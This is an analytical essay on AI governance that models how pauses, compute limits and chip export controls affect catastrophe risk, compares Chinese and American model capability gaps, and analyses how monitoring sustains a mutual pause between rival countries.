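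Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of a step risk. Postponing superintelligence leaves people exposed for longer to asteroid strikes and every other ongoing threat that a safe superintelligence might have removed.

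Suppose state hazard is 0.02 a month and the next step carries a hazard of 1.0 (both numbers are invented for illustration). If developers take the step now, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−1.0), or 63 percent. If they first pause for 12 months and learn nothing, the pause adds 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 to the hazard, which brings the total to 1.24 and the probability to 71 percent.

Now suppose safety research shrinks both hazards by 5 percent a month. After a year, the step hazard has fallen from 1.0 to 0.55. The pause adds 0.18, a little less than before because the state hazard falls while developers wait. The total is 0.73, which gives a probability of 52 percent.

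The break-even point follows from comparing what one more month costs with what it saves. Let w be the state hazard per month, m the monthly rate at which safety research shrinks later hazards, and Q all the hazard still ahead. A month of waiting adds w and removes about m × Q, so delay lowers total risk when

m × Q > w

In the example, safety research has to cut hazard by more than 2 percent a month. Binder (2021) had already derived essentially the same condition in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*.

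If research shrinks both hazards equally, another month of waiting always removes more risk than it adds, so it would be best to wait forever. In practice, learning slows once researchers have made the easy discoveries, and AI safety research doesn't reduce the risk from pandemics or asteroids. If the whole 0.02 a month came from such threats, the best pause in the example would last about 18 months. By then the step hazard would have fallen to 0.4, and another month of research would cut it by 5 percent, or 0.02, which is the same amount of risk that the month of waiting would add.

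### Pausing while compute grows

The economist Li Gan applies this reasoning to a single AI developer in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The period between them is the takeoff. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of a system with capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the pace of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Slower progress increases the total state hazard because the developer spends longer at each level of capability. It doesn't change the total step hazard, because a slower developer takes fewer steps per month but needs more months.

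The developer's compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, and better models make research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, divided equally between state and step hazard. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

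These inputs are judgements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also supposes that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard for the pause to have this effect. Nobody has measured that rate, and the starting risk is just as contested. One group of forecasters put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are between 5 and 10 percent.

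With these inputs, a month of delay at the start prevents far more hazard than it adds. The hazard still ahead is 1.39, so a month of safety research reduces it by about 0.12, while the first model's state hazard is only 0.002 a month. The net benefit of waiting then shrinks as the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains to be prevented. From month 15.9, waiting does more harm than good, even though safety research is as productive as before.

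In Gan's calibration, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute quadruples while the developer waits, so research resumes at twice its former speed and is still 35 percent faster at the end. The developer crosses the whole range in about 11 months instead of 18 and so spends less time with dangerous systems. The pause adds 0.03 of hazard, but the faster crossing removes 0.20. A developer that pauses later waits with a more dangerous model, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

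This is nearly the opposite of the overhang argument, in which faster progress after a pause is the main danger. Gan gets this result by assuming that step hazard is proportional to speed, so a developer that moves twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months. But step hazard could rise more than proportionally, for example if developers had no time to learn from one training run before starting the next. The result reverses if step hazard rises faster than about the 1.65th power of speed. If it rose with the square of speed, the early pause would increase the risk from 75 to about 78 percent under the same equations.

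Without useful safety research, steady slowing does worse than an early pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a rule that cuts the share of compute spent on capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent, which stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. In that case, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 points, because many of the extra months come when systems are already dangerous. Making the developer do its research with models 21 months out of date raises the risk by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end of the takeoff.

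For the same reason, a low monthly hazard doesn't guarantee a low total risk. Another rule in the paper slows the developer whenever the hazard would exceed about 5 percent a month. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, this rule delays development by more than four years and raises the overall risk by 20 percentage points.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) analyzes the same question for technology in general. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it lowers the total. The exception is when technology never becomes safe enough, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed.

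In this model, stagnation is the worst policy because any constant hazard, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk per month might fall, but people would live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

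The result holds if everything that affects risk speeds up together, but they give an example in which one factor doesn't. The hazard at time t is a danger that grows with technology, multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)² that lowers the hazard as time passes, regardless of technology. If technology stands still, total hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If the danger grows as the square root of 1 + t, total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If the danger grows as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

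A compute limit is closer to this example than to a slowdown of all technology. It holds back AI while vaccines, computer security and legislation continue to advance, although some of them would advance faster with better AI. A limit therefore helps more when safety improves with time than when it improves only with more advanced AI systems.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger that comes from progress itself. If the future holds a fixed series of risky experiments, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only giving some up reduces it. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases this kind of risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard. Gan's early pause depends on the same condition.

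There can then be a best speed, fast enough to get through dangerous states but not so fast that the steps become much riskier. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high, partly because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. That effect works over decades of economic growth and has little time to work in an AI takeoff lasting 18 months.

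### Whether to wait early or late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that they will die without it. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent.

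Since safety research lowers risk, it is more useful to ask how long to wait. In Bostrom's model, the state hazard is ordinary mortality, at about 2.5 percent a year. If the risk of launching is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if research in that year would remove at least about a tenth of that risk. The longest worthwhile waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed. Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

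Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once developers have the system they are worried about. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out. For many of his inputs, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

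In Gan's basic calibration, pausing at the beginning is best because knowledge gained from early models protects fully against later ones. When Gan drops that assumption, the result moves towards Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. But waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly more than pausing at once, from 75 percent to 27 percent rather than 30.

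A late pause depends on being able to stop at the right moment, when the system is at its most valuable and competitors are close behind. An early limit avoids that difficulty but may use up the available delay when researchers have little to study.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends heavily on his choice to weigh the deaths of existing people and set aside future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. In an introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that he might never do. Someone who wants only to minimise the chance of extinction would leave ordinary deaths out of the state hazard, and the break-even condition would then favour much longer waits. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating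 AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### From a pause to a compute limit

During a pause, developers stay at one level of capability. Under a compute limit, algorithms keep improving, so developers keep taking risky steps, and the extra months are spread over every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. Chips still accumulate under a cap on training runs, as they do during Gan's pause, but not under a freeze on all chips.

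Gan assumes that compute grows whatever the regulator does, but the same equations can be used to model a limit on compute. Without a limit, growing compute doubles research capacity every year, so 18 months provide as much research as 31.7 months at the starting level. If a government froze all compute at the start, the takeoff would therefore last 31.7 months. The next table compares that freeze with two other limits, assuming safety research is as productive as in Gan's calibration. One is a freeze that ends after 24 months, when compute immediately returns to where it would have been. The other lets compute double every 12 months instead of every six. The hazard columns show the total hazard in each half of the capability range.

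| Limit | Months in lower half | Months in upper half | Hazard in lower half | Hazard in upper half | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 2.9 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 75% |
| Permanent freeze | 24.1 | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 63% |
| Freeze lifted after 24 months | 24.0 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 52% |
| Compute doubles yearly | 18.3 | 4.2 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 71% |

All three limits leave the hazard in the lower half almost unchanged. Developers spend longer there, but they also know more about safety by the time they reach each level.

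The limits differ mainly in the upper half. Under the permanent freeze, developers enter it with nine more months of safety knowledge than they would have at full speed, and the hazard at that point is 0.035 a month instead of 0.11. They then take 7.6 months to cross it, compared with 2.9 without a limit, and the longer exposure offsets part of the benefit.

When the temporary freeze ends, developers have 16 times as much compute and research runs four times as fast. The monthly hazard immediately rises from 0.035 to 0.066, and it reaches 0.79 by the end of the takeoff. But the takeoff ends only 1.8 months after the freeze does, and two years of safety research have made every step less dangerous, so total risk is lower than under the permanent freeze.

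Doubling compute every year avoids any sudden jump, but it reduces risk by only four points, partly because it delays the end of the takeoff by just four and a half months. Some of that delay also comes at dangerous levels, so each month reduces risk by less than half as much as a month of delay under the temporary freeze.

### What could change the ranking

The ranking depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. Each column of the next table changes one of them and rescales the hazards so that the risk without a limit is still 75 percent.

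| Limit | Gan's calibration | Half of safety learning depends on the amount of compute | No safety learning | Step hazard rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Permanent freeze | 63% | 79% | 91% | 57% |
| Freeze lifted after 24 months | 52% | 63% | 74% | 57% |
| Compute doubles yearly | 71% | 76% | 81% | 66% |

If developers learn nothing from safety research, the temporary freeze delays the risk by eight months but leaves its size almost unchanged. The permanent freeze is much worse than no limit, because developers spend nearly three times as long with the most dangerous systems and are no better prepared for them.

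In Gan's calibration, safety research depends on its share of the developer's compute, so a freeze doesn't slow it. In the second column of results, half of safety learning instead grows with the square root of the amount of compute researchers have, and a permanent freeze raises the risk from 75 to 79 percent. A cap on training runs would do less harm in this case because safety researchers would keep their chips, though they would have no larger models to study.

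Regulators could protect safety research under either kind of limit by reserving compute for it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that moving compute from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, would cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but raises the risk on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. Taking compute away could therefore raise or lower the risk.

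If step hazard rises with the square of speed, the temporary freeze no longer has an advantage over the permanent one, and both lower the risk to 57 percent. If hazard rose more steeply, the permanent freeze would lower risk more. Because slower progress itself reduces risk in these cases, the rising limit is also more useful than in Gan's calibration.

The table probably also overstates the benefit of the temporary freeze, because it assumes that knowledge gained from weak models protects fully against strong ones. If researchers need time with each new generation of models, as Belrose argues, less than two months in the upper half would leave them little chance to find and fix new problems. Governments would also have very little time to impose another limit if something went wrong.

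A developer could use the extra compute more safely when a limit ends. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one policy devotes all compute to safety research for a year and then repeats the original 18-month schedule. Because compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The risk falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the paper assumes. The policy requires chips to accumulate during the wait, which also creates an overhang. Those chips can support better safety research if someone prevents developers from using them to speed up development. Customers would receive no service until the takeoff ended.

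Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that stretching the takeoff to 69 months would cut the risk from 75 to about 4 percent. This very low figure also reflects the assumption that learning never slows, so the 51 extra months of safety research alone make the final systems about 80 times less dangerous. If progress slows after the first year or two, as Bostrom expects, such a long delay would be much less valuable.

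### A limit that stops progress altogether

A much stricter limit might keep developers below the dangerous levels permanently. In Gan's calibration, state hazard at the start of the takeoff is 0.00235 a month. If nobody learned how to reduce it, ten years at that rate would carry a 25 percent risk, and catastrophe would eventually be almost certain, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of stagnation. If safety research kept removing 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month, the total risk would never exceed about 3 percent, however long the limit lasted.

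A halt is therefore a reasonable way to lower the risk if existing systems are fairly safe and becoming safer. It gives up any benefits of more advanced AI, including the longer lives that dominate Bostrom's calculation. It also has to last, because a limit that ends too early leaves most of the step hazard still to come, and by then better algorithms may have put the next step within reach of many more developers.

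## Whether rivals catch up during a restriction

A limit on compute that applies to every developer delays all of them. If it applies to only one country's developers, it can also change who leads. The closest thing to a test of this began in October 2022, when the United States started restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

### Four years of chip controls

The first rules blocked Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. A second set of rules blocked the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the much weaker H20. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, relented that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200.

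Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, had advised that the rules did not cover selling computing capacity because the seller ships nothing to the user (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS (2026) reversed this position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

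A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips that it knows are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers access through intermediaries, and chips already installed in a data centre that later takes on such customers. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for American companies operating there.

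### What DeepSeek's cost figure leaves out

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, many people concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming each H800 rented for $2 an hour. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

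The $5.6 million figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek said, its earlier research and experiments. If the final training run accounted for the same share of research compute spending as at Z.ai or MiniMax, that spending totaled roughly $25 million to $45 million. The $5.6 million figure also doesn't measure the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $60 million at $30,000 each.

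V3 was impressive engineering but a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. Nvidia had designed those chips, the H800s, to comply with the 2022 rules. The 2026 rule might not prevent a repeat. A company that rented 750 comparable chips could complete V3's final training run in about five months, though it would have none left for experiments.

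### How large the gap is now

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run, so researchers often compare the best open models with the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with three months between 2023 and late 2025. This estimate counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model is better by more than statistical error. If the open model has to score higher to count as caught up, the lag is six months. The average gap in capability was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

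The results depend a lot on the choice of tests. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. The forum post *How far behind are open models* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests.

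*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from February. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which requires a long chain of steps, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from October 2026. Epoch used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened.

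A lag measured in months can correspond to a large difference in what models can do. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, while the American models averaged 28.5. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

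Bloomberg Intelligence gave a much smaller figure in October 2026. It found the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9 percent in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But a gap in test scores does not show how far behind a model is in time, and two strong models can score alike on a test that is too easy for both. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

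A lag of roughly four to eight months fits most of this evidence. All the estimates compare released models, so the true gap is larger if American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

### Why the gap says little about compute limits

Nobody knows how far behind China would be in AI without compute controls, so the current gap doesn't show what effect the controls have had. Critics can point out that China is less than a year behind after four years of controls, and supporters can reply that it is still behind despite having many excellent researchers.

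Besides using older chips and renting new ones, Chinese companies could get around the controls by buying smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's B300s, which the rules bar from China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, so estimates of China's compute could be badly wrong. *The Closing Window* adds that governments expecting a future ban might stockpile chips, so announcing a limit in advance could weaken it.

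Chinese developers can also learn from American ones without using many chips. They read published research, and American companies accuse them of distilling closed models, which several Chinese developers deny. If followers advance mainly in these ways, they could stay close behind even with very little compute, but they would find it hard to take the lead.

DeepSeek's models are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that V3.2, released a year later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. Training compute rose by about a quarter, yet capability rose by 13 points on Epoch's index, compared with the 8 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. A shortage of chips for training therefore did not stop DeepSeek from improving. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from its own research and how much came from other companies' methods or models.

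The shortage also seems to be hurting Chinese laboratories. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they struggle to attract researchers from the United States, partly because they have less compute to test new ideas. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months.

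The effect of the government's restrictions on compute rentals will be hard to isolate because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how much compute Chinese developers lost and how much they had been learning from closed models.

### Training a model and running it

Chip controls restrict training more than use. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a copy can run on only a few. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, even very strict chip controls will not keep a small group from using it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. In this case a lead of a few months helps mainly by letting defenders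 use the better model first.

Running a model for millions of customers, or as thousands of automated researchers, takes many chips. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute might match the rival's best model but run only a tenth as many copies. Lags in capability therefore understate how much the controls limit a country's total use of AI. That total would matter a great deal if AI systems started doing most AI research.

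Chinese companies are trying to get more out of each chip. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek claims that V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of the text it is working on. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated network attack costs $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Efficiency only partly explains the low prices, because Chinese companies are also fighting a price war.

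Chinese chips are probably less of a handicap for running models than for training them. Training depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic, while generating text often depends on how fast it can read its memory. Nvidia's Rubin can do up to 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but reads its memory only about five times as fast.

### How long a lead lasts

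In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argues that American companies can slow down for safety only by as much as their lead over China, so they should make that lead as large as possible. Qian thinks people exaggerate the danger that rivals will not wait, which is the usual objection to any slowdown. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse, because nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

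A six-month lead may allow a pause of more than six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6 percent. When the leader stops, the follower moves quickly at first because it has a lot to copy. As the gap closes it has less left to learn, and it has to cover the last stretch mainly by its own research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed a, and the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

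ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. The ratio δG/a compares how much of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion with how much comes from its own work. At a ratio of about 4, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan used them to calculate how much of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader, and got 81 percent. Nobody has measured that share, and it changes substantially with the assumed lead. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the simpler formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

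The leader can gain time by using better security to slow diffusion or chip controls to slow the follower's own research. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, slowing either by 10 percent gains the leader about 0.6 months. Halving diffusion gains 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gains 1.5. The same calibration suggests that the leader could slow down a lot without being overtaken, because at equal capability the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could match that speed with less than 1 percent of its own compute. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to respond if the follower sped up.

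A slowdown that makes one country safer can make the world less safe. In Gan's calibration, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. If the leader instead caps its monthly hazard, the risk rises to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are very capable, and the follower nearly catches up without taking the same care. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If the follower continues anyway, the risk with the 12-month pause is 94 percent.

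### Why a mutual pause becomes harder to keep

If both countries pause, the follower doesn't gain on the leader as long as it keeps to the agreement. But if chips keep accumulating, a country that cheats later has more compute to cheat with. Gan again assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year. After two years, a secret project could do its own research four times as fast as at the start, and would catch the halted leader in 5.7 months instead of 12.

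The other country has to discover the secret project and restart its own program within that time. Gan asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive, scoring the outcomes for each country as 2.5 for a kept agreement, 3.2 for successful cheating and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32 percent. If m is the expected number of detections per month and w the number of months available, this means

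1 − exp(−m × w) ≥ 0.32, or m ≥ 0.383 / w

Each country loses 27 × m from monitoring, in the same units, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The agreement therefore needs at least 27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.9 months of warning.

| Months into the pause | Months to catch up in secret | Detections per month needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
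| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so the agreement is worth keeping only until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is worth keeping until month 31.8. By then, less than five months of the planned 36-month pause remain, which is too little time for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts.

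This amount of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either country gains from the agreement even on the first day.

### Assumptions behind the dates

The general result that warning time shrinks as chips accumulate is much more reliable than the dates. Gan says the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

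| Change to the main example | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

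The result for diffusion is the most worrying. A follower that depends mostly on its own research doesn't slow down much as it approaches the leader, and its research speeds up as it gets more chips. If a follower six months behind gained nothing from diffusion, the agreement would never hold at the assumed monitoring cost. If China became better at independent research, partly because of export controls, a future pause could therefore be harder to maintain even if the measured gap stayed the same.

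The model also treats overtaking a halted leader as a decisive victory. That may be right if a temporary lead gives a country a large military advantage. But in Gan's calibration, a country that cheats for the whole three years gets ahead and still loses the race. Once it is in front, it has nobody to copy, and the original leader finishes first after restarting on schedule.

The risks in the game are much lower than those in the rest of the paper. Racing carries a 40 percent risk in the game but 80 percent in the main calibration. The agreement depends on a threat to resume racing if the other side cheats. At 80 percent, a government that discovered cheating would at first prefer to stay paused, so its threat would not be credible. The agreement would hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4.

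### Slowing the clock by limiting chips

Growing compute shortens the warning time, so a mutual pause should last longer if the countries also limit the supply of chips. Under the same equations, freezing compute from the first day keeps the catch-up time constant at about 15 months. Catching up takes longer than 12 months even at the start because the secret project gains no chips while it works.

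Slower compute growth also helps. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the follower's catch-up time would not fall to 6.9 months until about month 42. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a mid-range rate for Plan A's five-year pause, that drop would take about 65 months, slightly longer than the pause. Plan A could therefore pass this test, but only if it restrained chip growth and Gan's other assumptions held.

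The freeze would also have to cover secret projects, which could keep adding smuggled chips or making their own. Better algorithms could have the same effect as more chips. Suppose researchers who were outside the agreement or ignored it kept improving algorithmic efficiency by 3x a year, and a secret project could use each gain as fully as extra compute. The warning time would then become too short after about 25 months, even if nobody built another chip.
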